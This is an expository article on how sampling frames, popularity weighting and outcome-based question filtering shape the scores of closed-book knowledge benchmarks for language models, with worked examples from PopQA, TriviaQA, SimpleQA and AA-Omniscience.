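# Sampling frames and popularity weighting in tests of what language models know

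## What a knowledge test estimates

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text a user gives it, and it picks up many facts in the process. Researchers measure how many with closed-book questions, such as "Where was the basketball player Michael Jordan born?", which the model must answer without search or other tools. A test made of such questions, called a benchmark, usually has between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of them. The score is the percentage the model answers correctly, and readers tend to treat it as a measure of what the model knows.

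Generalizing from a few thousand answers to millions of facts is much like generalizing from a thousand poll respondents to a whole country. Survey statisticians have worked out what can go wrong in this kind of inference, and their terms apply to language models almost unchanged.

### Facts as triples

Many tests take their questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Two large ones are Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, place of birth, Brooklyn). Leaving out one part turns the fact into a question. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) builds a test this way from a copy of Wikidata frozen on 20 July 2026. Most of its questions give the subject and the relation and ask for the object, such as the city where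 the assassination of Solomon Mikhoels took place (Minsk). Others give the relation and the object and ask for the subject. The test has 18,486 questions, made from 11,779 facts.

Since some facts yield more than one question, an average over questions is not quite an average over facts. Relations with many objects are a bigger problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, a dataset paper, treats the Nobel Prize in Physics (2026) together with all its laureates as a single item, which could be counted as one fact or as more than two hundred. The evaluator has to choose how to count such items before drawing any questions, because the choice determines what unit the final percentage is based on.

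### The score as an estimate

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and described the items in any benchmark as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set". Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random selection for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

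A score might stand for either of two quantities, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and it has a wider margin of error because the test includes only some of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

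Which questions count as "similar" depends on how the test's questions were chosen. If a test's builders took all their questions from biographies of famous people, the universe of similar questions is also about famous people. A margin of error computed for that universe accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for the difference between what a model knows about famous people and what it knows about everyone else. Describing that difference requires the terms of survey sampling.

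### A telephone poll

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of American adults have health insurance. The target population is the full set of people the pollster wants to draw a conclusion about, here all American adults. The estimand is the exact quantity to estimate, here the share with insurance, counting each adult once. The pollster cannot draw names directly from "all adults" and must use an actual list, called the sampling frame. In this example, the frame is a list of landline numbers.

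The US Census Bureau's *Glossary* uses a similar example, a presidential poll meant to cover registered voters that includes only those who can be reached by telephone. How much this matters depends on who is missing. *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2024) estimates from in-person interviews that 76.0% of American adults in the second half of 2023 lived in households with only mobile telephones, and 0.5% in households with no telephone. A landline frame misses both groups, which make up 76.5% of adults. Mobile-only adults are also less likely than adults with landlines to have health insurance.

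Coverage error is the error that arises because the frame omits part of the target population. NCES's *Statistical Standards*, the rules of the US National Center for Education Statistics, define it as the discrepancy between a statistic on the frame population and the same statistic on the target population. For an average, and for omissions only, it has a simple form:

coverage error = share missing from the frame × (average inside the frame − average among the missing)

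As an invented example, suppose 90% of adults with landlines have insurance and 80% of those without do. A landline poll finds 90%. The true figure is about 82%, so the error is nearly 8 points, and calling more landlines will not shrink it. (The same happens in evaluations of AI systems. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) oversampled the chatbot replies that users had rejected, and the bias persisted as the sample grew.) In late 2005, according to Blumberg and Luke, only a little over one home in ten lacked a landline, so the same 10-point difference would have produced an error of about one point. A modern frame with both landline and mobile numbers misses mainly the 0.5% with no telephone. Even if those people differed from everyone else by 40 points, the error would be 0.2 points.

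A sampling frame can omit many people with little effect on the estimate if they resemble the rest, or a few people even if they are very unusual. The estimate can be badly wrong when the frame omits most of the population and the omitted part behaves differently. Lists of facts about the world often have both problems.

The other two terms, inclusion probability and design weight, apply to items on the frame. An item's inclusion probability is the chance that it enters the sample. Its design weight is one divided by that chance, which is the number of frame items it represents. Suppose the pollster calls 500 of 50,000 numbers in a city and 500 of 5,000 in the countryside around it. City numbers have an inclusion probability of 1 in 100 and a weight of 100; rural numbers have 1 in 10 and a weight of 10. If 60% of city respondents and 40% of rural ones say yes, the plain average of the 1,000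 answers is 50%, but the weighted average, which estimates the share for the whole area, is 58%. Somebody without a telephone has an inclusion probability of zero and therefore no design weight, so weighting can correct for deliberate imbalance within the frame but not for people missing from it.

### Three target populations

A knowledge test has at least three reasonable target populations, whereas a poll's target population is usually obvious. The same model can score very differently depending on which population the test is meant to represent.

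An evaluator may want to count every recorded fact once, as a measure of how much of the written record the model holds. Or the evaluator may weight facts by how often people ask about them, which measures how often users get a right answer. The third option is to weight facts by the cost of an error, so that a wrong drug dose counts for more than a wrong film director. In symbols, with yᵢ equal to 1 if the model knows fact i and 0 if it does not, and vᵢ for the importance of that fact, the estimand is

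θ = Σ vᵢyᵢ / Σ vᵢ

where the sums run over the whole target population. Setting every vᵢ to 1 gives the first version. Setting vᵢ to the number of times people ask gives the second, and setting it to the cost of a mistake gives the third.

A model has no single "real" knowledge score, because the score depends on how facts are weighted. Suppose 5% of facts are famous and 95% are obscure, and a model knows 90% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. If each fact counts equally, the model scores 23.5%. If facts are weighted by how often users ask about them, and famous facts attract 80% of questions, it scores 76%. If they are weighted by the harm a wrong answer would cause, and obscure facts account for 70% of that harm, it scores 41%.

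The importance weights vᵢ are part of the question the evaluator is asking, while design weights correct for how the sample was drawn. To estimate from a sample, the evaluator multiplies the two. According to *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring visibility in AI answers, if the evaluator has defined the population in advance, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but does not automatically change the estimand. If the test's own items and weights define the population, changing the weights changes the estimand.

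Neither of the first two populations comes as a ready-made list. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the query logs of search engines and major language models are not public, and that even the largest knowledge graphs are sparse, especially for unpopular facts. Similarly, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) finds that popular entities in DBpedia have more triples than others, and that those triples come from better Wikipedia entries and are more likely to have had a human check. Counting every recorded fact once therefore gives popular entities more weight. If a famous politician has 400 recorded facts and a village mayor has 4, the politician counts a hundred times as much.

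A company with its own search engine can see directly what people look up. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian search firm Yandex, describes two tests that draw on this kind of data. For WikiWebFacts, the company chose encyclopedia articles that came up often in its search results, rather than random ones, and added questions from users' searches. For HardMultiQA, editors started from queries to the company's chatbot, but many of those had no clear standard of correctness, so the editors wrote new questions on the same topics. Even with access to the logs, the company produced tests that differ noticeably from a plain sample of what people ask.

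Still, the choice of population affects the scores. On TriviaQA, an English trivia test, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super base model beat Yandex's own model by 89.8% to 79.0%. On WikiWebFacts, Yandex's model won by 86.5% to 72.8%. Language must explain much of this, since Yandex built its model for Russian-speaking users, who ask about different books, laws and places. The right test for choosing a model may therefore depend on where its users live.

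Another reason the cost-weighted population is hard to list is that someone has to decide how serious each mistake is. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, argues for breaking down test results by frequency, by how critical the domain is, or by representational importance. As an example of what a single average can hide, it describes a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy that may consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer.

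### The long tail

The differences among the three targets matter more because people spread their attention unevenly. A few entities attract most of the attention and most attract almost none, a pattern known as the long tail. Badhe and colleagues describe the frequency of facts in web text as roughly a power law. In the simplest power law, the tenth most popular item gets a tenth as much attention as the first, and the ten-thousandth gets a ten-thousandth as much.

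Popularity falls off steeply among films. Sun and colleagues sorted some 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes. The top 767 titles account for about a third of all votes, the next 4,113 for another third, and the remaining 7,536,482 for the rest. Evaluators call such groups popularity bands and name them head, torso and tail, from most to least popular. On average, a title in this head has nearly ten thousand times as many votes as one in the tail.

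A sample of 5,000 titles drawn from that list with equal chances would contain, on average, about three titles from the torso and half a title from the head, with the rest from the tail. It would represent the database fairly but be nearly useless for judging how a model handles films that people have heard of. Drawing in proportion to votes gives about a third from each band, so about 1,700 titles represent the 7.5 million obscure ones. This is why many test builders treat each band as a stratum, a group that they sample separately to fix its share of the test. The inclusion probabilities then differ enormously between bands, and the plain average over questions depends on how many the builder takes from each.

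### From population to score

The first step from a target population to a reported score is choosing a frame, which introduces coverage error. A frame built from Wikidata omits whatever Wikidata lacks, and test builders then narrow it further. For *PROOF*, one expert reviewed 14,932 pairs of entity class and property and marked 3,213 as relevant. Facts under the other 11,719 could not enter the test.

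The next step is a filter, which removes unsuitable items and can introduce selection error if the items kept differ from those removed. The dataset with the Nobel Prize example began with 8,422 awards. A popularity cut left 4,168, a validity check left 206 and a manual check left 175, about 2% of the original list. There are good reasons to drop a question with an ambiguous answer, but the score then reflects performance on well-known awards with tidy records, and it is a guess that a model does as well on the others.

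The evaluator also needs a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in for how well known something is. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a dataset paper, collects several: Wikipedia page views, incoming links, edits, page length, and the number of Wikidata triples that mention the entity. Any of these can misclassify an entity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) acknowledges that an entity prominent in non-English text or in specialist writing may have few page views and still be familiar to a model. If such an entity is placed in the tail band and the model answers correctly, the test overestimates the model's knowledge of obscure things.

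Dividing the proxy into bands adds grouping error, because one average represents everything between two cut points. The entities in a band may also differ from what its label suggests. *RiDiC* set its popularity tiers using all the entities in a class but sampled only from those with fuller Wikipedia pages, so its lowest tier represents only the better-documented obscure entities.

The evaluator then combines the bands and risks weighting error, where the average's weights do not match the intended population. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of grievance in online posts, states that without inclusion probabilities, a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of strata "estimates no well-defined quantity". That seems right for knowledge tests too. If a builder takes a thousand questions from each band and reports the overall percentage, a reader needs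 to know how many facts or user questions each band represents.

Grading comes last, and I use the term to include the wording of the question and the rule for marking the answer. Faults in grading are measurement error.

The effect of prompt wording on accuracy can be large. Chetvergov and colleagues kept facts, answer options and correct answers fixed and changed only the neutral instructions around them. Among 18 fairly small open models, the most extreme effects came from a request for concision, which lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found much less movement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, where average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings.

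Messing's framework, total evaluation error, adapts the practice in survey statistics of treating every stage of a measurement as a source of error. It matters most where another language model does the marking. On a set of 141 safety items, the choice of marking model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding questions does not reduce the variance from the marking model. Using three marking models and three wordings instead of one of each, with the same 141 items, cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

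## The lists from which questions are drawn

Nobody has a list of all facts, so the builder of a knowledge test either starts from a list compiled for another purpose or pays people to write a new one. Each kind of list has a rule, often informal, for what it includes. A fact that fails the rule cannot enter the test, however many questions the builder draws.

### Knowledge graphs and encyclopedias

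A fact enters a knowledge graph when a person or a program records it as a triple of subject, relation and object. This format suits birthplaces, film directors and capital cities, but not the reasons a bridge collapsed or the steps for setting a broken wrist.

Records also become thin and unreliable for obscure subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, includes an audit of 557 Wikidata-based questions about obscure things. Some of the recorded answers were wrong or out of date. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, though it had moved to San Jose in 2019. Other questions could not be answered as written, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", because there are several Putnams. At two of the most obscure levels, every question originally asked for a founding year, and the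 researchers had to find river mouths, sculptors and capes to ask about in order to reach 16 kinds of fact.

Encyclopedia articles contain many facts that nobody has turned into triples. Yandex used a language model to extract facts from article text and write questions about them for the encyclopedia part of its WikiWebFacts test. Human annotators then checked that each answer was unambiguous. *ListQA* (2026) takes its questions from Wikipedia tables, and its answers are whole lists. About 78% of its questions are about entities in the United States.

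The subject still needs a Wikipedia article, though. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles. In a random sample of 1,000, Wikipedia covered the subjects of only 567. A test based on Wikipedia could not check the other 433. The model may have made up some of those subjects, so the result doesn't measure how much Wikipedia leaves out. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which elicits facts from models without a fixed list of questions, has a similar problem. The reference text neither supported nor contradicted most of the statements that the paper's checker failed to confirm.

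### Search queries and quizzes

Natural Questions starts from queries that people typed into Google. According to *PiCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, annotators marked a Wikipedia paragraph that answers the query and, where possible, a short answer within it. The dataset has about 307,000 training questions and 8,000 test questions. Researchers use NQ-Open, a version without the Wikipedia pages, for closed-book testing.

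A fact gets onto this list only if somebody wondered about it and an annotator found it in Wikipedia. Facts that people already know or don't know to ask about are largely absent. Yandex also limited the search-based part of its test to queries likely to have short factual answers, which excludes questions such as why a boiler is leaking.

TriviaQA comes from trivia and quiz sources. Quiz writers want questions that contestants have some chance of answering, so they favor facts that are at least slightly famous. This may be why small models do well on quizzes. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), a study of 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, includes a test of five open models small enough to run on a home computer. All five reproduced most of the question-answering ability of Watson, the IBM system that beat the show's champions in 2011. Quizzes also vary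 by country, and *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) uses a collection that volunteers wrote in six European languages.

### Forums and expert writers

*LPFQA* (2025) has 502 questions in 20 fields, drawn from professional forums, which hold questions not found in quizzes. Its builders collected discussion threads and filtered them by date, views, replies and votes. A model that can read images turned screenshots of the threads into questions and answers, and another model removed duplicates and ambiguous items. Experts then checked and corrected the rest. The builders then ran several models on the questions and added or removed questions to balance the difficulty.

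The questions are spread unevenly across fields. Physics, mathematics and biology supply 190 of the 502 questions, while medicine has 16, law has 15 and data science has 3. The overall score (47.3 for GPT-5, the best of 12 models in 2025) therefore mostly reflects performance in the sciences and engineering. Not every question comes from professional practice. One published example began with a forum user stuck on a multiple-choice question about motor neurons.

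A forum contains what professionals are willing to write for strangers. It will have little on trade secrets, skills that people learn by watching, or routines so familiar that nobody asks about them. Badhe and colleagues report that such tacit and procedural knowledge, including diagnostic workflows and legal procedures, is also rare in training text. The facts missing from a list drawn from a forum may therefore be harder for models than the facts on it. *ORQA* (2026) addresses the same kind of knowledge with 480 questions organized by occupation, but someone still has to put the knowledge into words before it can become a question.

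Hiring people to write questions makes a test depend on the writers' habits instead of an existing list. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined all of them and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and all 117 come from one contributor. A model could gain 2.7 percentage points on the test by memorizing one table of founding dates. Without the Colombian questions, only 234 (5.4% of the test) concern the Global South.

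Zahra and colleagues also state that every SimpleQA question requires verification in English-language archives. However, they gave every question a score that means "Primarily English; alternatives exist", and this weaker claim seems safer.

### Language, region and date

An English test can be translated to cover other languages, but the Thai or Russian version will contain the questions that English speakers thought of and leave out what Thai or Russian speakers would have asked. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages, found that scores on locally sourced questions and on questions translated from English differed by almost 15 points, averaged across models. The gap exceeds 20 points for some combinations of model and language, according to the review of earlier work in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026).

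The ranking of models in *MultiLoKo* did not change, however. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, using sources such as French legal records and Korean dictionaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 55.1%. The ranking of models on *MSQA* differed sharply from the ranking on SimpleQA. The two findings are compatible because *MultiLoKo* compares similar kinds of questions from different places, while *MSQA* and SimpleQA also differ in subject matter and in how their builders chose difficult items. A translated test may be good enough for picking the better of two models, but it is a poor guide to how well either one serves Thai users.

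Rules about dates exclude more facts. SimpleQA bars answers that change, and Chen and colleagues accept only facts established by the end of 2023. These rules keep the answer key valid but limit the score to settled facts. Among older facts, Badhe and colleagues describe a "Forgotten Past" of historical facts with little presence on the modern web, especially in regions that digitized their records late.

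News articles can supply recent facts. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) made 2,100 five-option questions from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. In a test with web search turned off, accuracy was 51–61%, compared with 89–97% with search. With search, accuracy averaged 79% on Hindi questions and 89–91% in the other five languages, a gap that an English-only list would not have shown.

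### One model on two lists

A model's score can vary widely with the list from which questions are drawn. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on TriviaQA and on PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata triples about both popular and obscure entities. The model answered 82.27% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 34.34% of the PopQA questions, a difference of about 48 points.

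Both tests asked for a short written answer and used the same sampling settings and marking program. The program took the last line of the reply, or whatever followed the word "ANSWER:", converted it to lowercase, removed punctuation, and looked for the reference answer or a known alias. A reply of "I don't know" counted as wrong.

All 18 models in the study did better on TriviaQA than on PopQA, by between 6 and 51 points. The choice of list also affects how much models seem to improve with size. Accuracy rose by 58 points on TriviaQA and by 15 on PopQA from the smallest to the largest of six Qwen3 models.

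*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama model with a different prompt and a somewhat different marking rule. The model scored 74.67% on TriviaQA, 44.93% on NQ-Open, 31.97% on PopQA and 5.69% on SimpleQA. The first three scores are in roughly the order the entry rules would suggest, with quiz facts the easiest, then facts that people search for, then database entries. The SimpleQA score is so low partly because OpenAI favored questions that its own earlier models got wrong.

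Another model, Qwen3-8B, appears in four studies with different protocols, so readers can compare the effect of the list with the effect of everything else.

| Study | Reasoning before the answer | Marking | PopQA | TriviaQA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Thinking mode off | Exact or partial match | 23.38% | 66.43% | 43.05 |
| Fan and colleagues | Brief, on request | Partial match in either direction | 21.45% | 63.75% | 42.30 |
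| *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) | Thinking mode on | Exact match | 21.09% | 61.98% | 40.89 |
| *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) | Not specified | Exact match | 43.8% | 61.1% | 17.3 |

In the first three studies, each score changes by less than 5 points with the protocol but by more than 40 with the list. The fourth study's PopQA score is an outlier. That study used only 12,509 of the 14,267 PopQA questions, but this cannot be the main reason for the difference. A model that scores 23% on the full list answers about 3,300 questions correctly, so even if all of those were among the 12,509, its score would rise only to about 27%. The prompt or the marking probably explains the rest of the difference, and the agreement among the other three studies is stronger evidence than this one result.

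Newer models still get many PopQA questions wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini was wrong on 53.3% of the PopQA questions it answered and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 44.4%. Both attempted nearly all the questions. By comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super scored 89.8% on TriviaQA in Yandex's tests. The models and protocols differ, so the size of the gap between PopQA and TriviaQA is uncertain, but it does not seem to have closed.

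### Separating the list from the wording and the format

Answer format cannot explain the 48-point gap, since PopQA and TriviaQA both ask for short written answers. Format does matter when only one test is multiple choice. Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots one day's questions with and without answer options, and across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average without the options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that five models scored 9.2 points higher on 50 MMLU questions when given the options, but it found no clear difference on ten factual questions about AI. An evaluator who compares a multiple-choice score from one list with a free-response score from another could easily mistake a ten-point effect of format for a difference in knowledge.

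Question wording is harder to rule out. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, cite earlier findings that paraphrasing a question changes which facts a model expresses, and they credit a model with a fact only if it answers two different wordings correctly. PopQA's questions are worded quite differently from TriviaQA's. Hu and colleagues single out one PopQA question, "What genre is My Family?", as underspecified. The expected answer is "sitcom", because My Family is a British television series, but nothing in the question indicates that it is about television. A quiz writer would normally add a clue, such as the name of an actor.

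Some of the 48 points must therefore come from vague questions rather than ignorance of the facts. Researchers could measure how many by rewriting a few hundred PopQA questions as quiz clues, reducing the same number of TriviaQA questions to bare templates, and testing one model on both the original and reworded versions. The difference in score between wordings of the same facts would be the effect of wording, and the remaining difference between the lists would be closer to a difference in knowledge. Until then, the 48 points are best read as the total effect of choosing one list over the other, including its style of question.

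### From a gap to a coverage error

Coverage error depends on the target population, so the 48-point gap is not itself a coverage error. As in the telephone poll, the bias is m(C − O), where m is the share of the population that the frame omits, C is the average accuracy on the facts it covers, and O is the average accuracy on the facts it omits.

Suppose an evaluator cares about a population in which 30% of facts are like those in TriviaQA and 70% like those in PopQA. With the Llama scores from Hu and colleagues, accuracy over that population is 0.3 × 82.27 + 0.7 × 34.34, or 48.7%. The bias is 0.7 × (82.27 − 34.34), or +33.6 points, for a test drawn only from TriviaQA and 0.3 × (34.34 − 82.27), or −14.4 points, for one drawn only from PopQA.

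Adding trivia questions makes the score more precise but does not reduce its bias. The standard error falls from about 1.7 points with 500 random questions to about 0.2 with 50,000, but the score converges on 82.3%, the average for trivia, rather than 48.7%, the average for the intended population. The larger test is in one way worse, because its 95% confidence interval of about 81.9% to 82.6% makes the score look accurate when it is more than 30 points too high. Only questions from the missing part of the population can reduce the bias.

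Often nobody has tested the omitted facts, so O is unknown. But O must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits what the accuracy over the whole population can be. Suppose a model scores 70% on a list that covers 56.7% of the target population, the share of subjects that Wikipedia covered in *LLMpedia*. Its accuracy over the whole population is 39.7% if it knows none of the omitted facts and 83.0% if it knows all of them. Evaluators could narrow this range by testing the model on even a small random sample of the omitted facts.

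### Drawing an entity, then a relation, then a fact

The way facts are drawn from a list also affects which ones a test represents. Test builders who use a knowledge graph often draw in stages, choosing first an entity, then a relation such as "place of birth", then a fact. If every entity is equally likely to be chosen, each fact about a well-documented entity is less likely to be drawn, on average, because that entity's chance is split among more facts.

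A hypothetical graph has three entities and 12 facts. A city has eight facts: five twin towns, plus its country, mayor and river. A novelist has three facts, each under a different relation. A village has only a founding year. The model knows three of the twin towns, the city's other three facts and one fact about the novelist. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a single draw selects a particular fact.

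| Facts | Number | Known | Draw any fact | Draw entity, then fact | Draw entity, relation, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's twin towns | 5 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/60 |
| City's other facts | 3 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| Novelist's facts | 3 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Village's founding year | 1 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected score | | | 58% | 36% | 41% |

Each column uses the same model and facts, but the expected score ranges from 36% to 58%. When the builder draws an entity and then a fact, the village's founding year is eight times as likely to enter the test as any one fact about the city. When the builder draws an entity, then a relation, then a fact, the founding year is 20 times as likely to enter as any one of the city's twin towns.

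Drawing in stages can keep a test built from a large graph from filling up with twin towns. An average that counts each entity once is also a legitimate estimand, as long as the evaluator states that it is the one being used. To estimate the average over facts from a staged sample, the evaluator applies design weights. For the entity-then-fact draw, these are 24 for a city fact, 9 for a novelist fact and 3 for the village fact, which brings the expected 36% back to 58%. If the builder also asks questions in reverse, as Chetvergov and colleagues do, a fact that links two entities may enter the sample through either one, and the evaluator has to add the two chances together when calculating its weight.

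These weights require a record of how many relations and facts each entity had on the day of the draw. If the builder publishes only the questions and answers, other researchers have to reconstruct those counts from an old copy of the graph.

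## Questions kept or dropped because of how models answered

Many test builders try out questions on models before publishing a test and keep the ones the models get wrong. This is selection on the outcome, because whether a question enters the test depends on how some model answered it. It changes what the score measures and can lower some models' scores more than others'.

### Two models that know equally much

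In a hypothetical population of 10,000 facts, models A and B each know 7,000, and B knows 1,200 of the 3,000 that A misses. So there are 5,800 facts that both models know and 1,800 that neither knows. The table shows how the models score under different rules for keeping questions.

| Questions kept | Number | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Those A misses | 3,000 | 0% | 40% |
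| Those B misses | 3,000 | 40% | 0% |
| Those at least one model misses | 4,200 | 29% | 29% |
| Those both miss | 1,800 | 0% | 0% |
| Those A knows | 7,000 | 100% | 83% |

If the builder keeps only the questions A missed, B appears far more knowledgeable than A, although the two know the same amount. B's score also falls, from 70% to 40%, because models learn from similar text and tend to miss the same obscure facts. If the gaps in their knowledge were unrelated, B would still score 70%. Filtering against one model therefore makes the test harder for all of them, most of all for the model used in the filter and probably next for its close relatives. A later version of A that could answer only 300 of the 3,000 remaining questions would score 10%.

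Some research needs the opposite filter, as in the last row. Dutta and colleagues use their two-wording rule this way because they study how context affects a model's recall of facts it has already learned. Their results therefore apply only to those facts.

### Tests written against particular models

OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is the best-known test of this kind. Question writers saw how four OpenAI models answered each question, and could continue with it only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the process, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and the test more useful for small models.

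The filter was fairly lenient, since a question passed even if three of the four models got it right. That helps explain why GPT-4o could still answer 38.2% of the questions correctly. "I don't know" did not count as a wrong answer, so if every model either answered correctly or declined, the writer had to start again with a new question. SimpleQA therefore leans toward facts that GPT-4 models got wrong rather than facts they said they didn't know.

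Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions were clearly hard for it too. But the check cannot show that the filter lowered both families' scores by the same amount. (In the example, B also scores well below its true 70%.) Comparing the two is also harder because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%.

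Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from early 2025, used a stricter rule. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its builders tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This is close to the row of the table in which both models score zero, so the rule largely explains the low first scores. Scores have since risen, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined 1,000-question version, with 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half.

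### Filters and faulty answer keys

A filter that keeps the questions a model gets wrong also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because the true answer to those is marked wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions (2%) have a wrong key, and the model knows the answers to 70% of the rest. The filter keeps the 2,940 questions the model really missed and all 200 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up 6.4% of the test.

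As a safeguard, a second person answered each SimpleQA question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions have problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA test to 1,000 questions in stages and recorded the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the attempted ones.

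| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Sources that restrict AI companies' use of their pages removed | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Answer types and topics rebalanced | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Questions with conflicting sources corrected or removed | 1,073 | 56.5% |
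| Acceptable ranges added for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Repairing the answer key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0% to 58.4%. To leave room for future improvement, Haas and colleagues then discarded 73 questions that all the leading models in their filter had answered correctly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered all 73 correctly, and one treats the F1 as a plain percentage, removing them would lower its score to about 55.4%. The actual score was 55.6%, so almost all of the final drop comes from removing questions the model had answered correctly.

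Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty in the earlier stages. When several questions shared a source, they picked at random among those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, if there were any. They also favored the hardest questions when removing near-duplicates and when rebalancing the test. They rebalanced it because 32.8% of the answers were dates and too many questions were about science and technology.

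Using one model from each of three companies spreads the handicap across those companies. However, every question had already passed OpenAI's original filter, which used only OpenAI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified may be partly due to that filter, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

### Removing questions that models have learned

A builder can also filter a test again after publishing it. Artificial Analysis did this with AA-Omniscience, a test of professional and academic knowledge that it released in 2025.

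The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a group combining science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages, but the questions are not a sample of what people in those jobs need to know.

An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and people reviewed the results. The agent looked for short, exact answers such as names, dates and numbers, and revised questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for a version of Python was last modified, because the answer is a fact about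 the document rather than about Python. The builders also ran every question on models from many leading labs and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough.

The questions are closed-book, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the answers. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so guessing can push it below zero. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Because the questions were filtered for difficulty, that figure does not estimate how much professional knowledge the two models had.

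Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience on 27 October 2026. It removed questions that models had largely mastered or that it had already made public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median drop was 0.6, so a minority of models must have fallen much further than the rest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower scores to the new dataset, not to any decline in the models.

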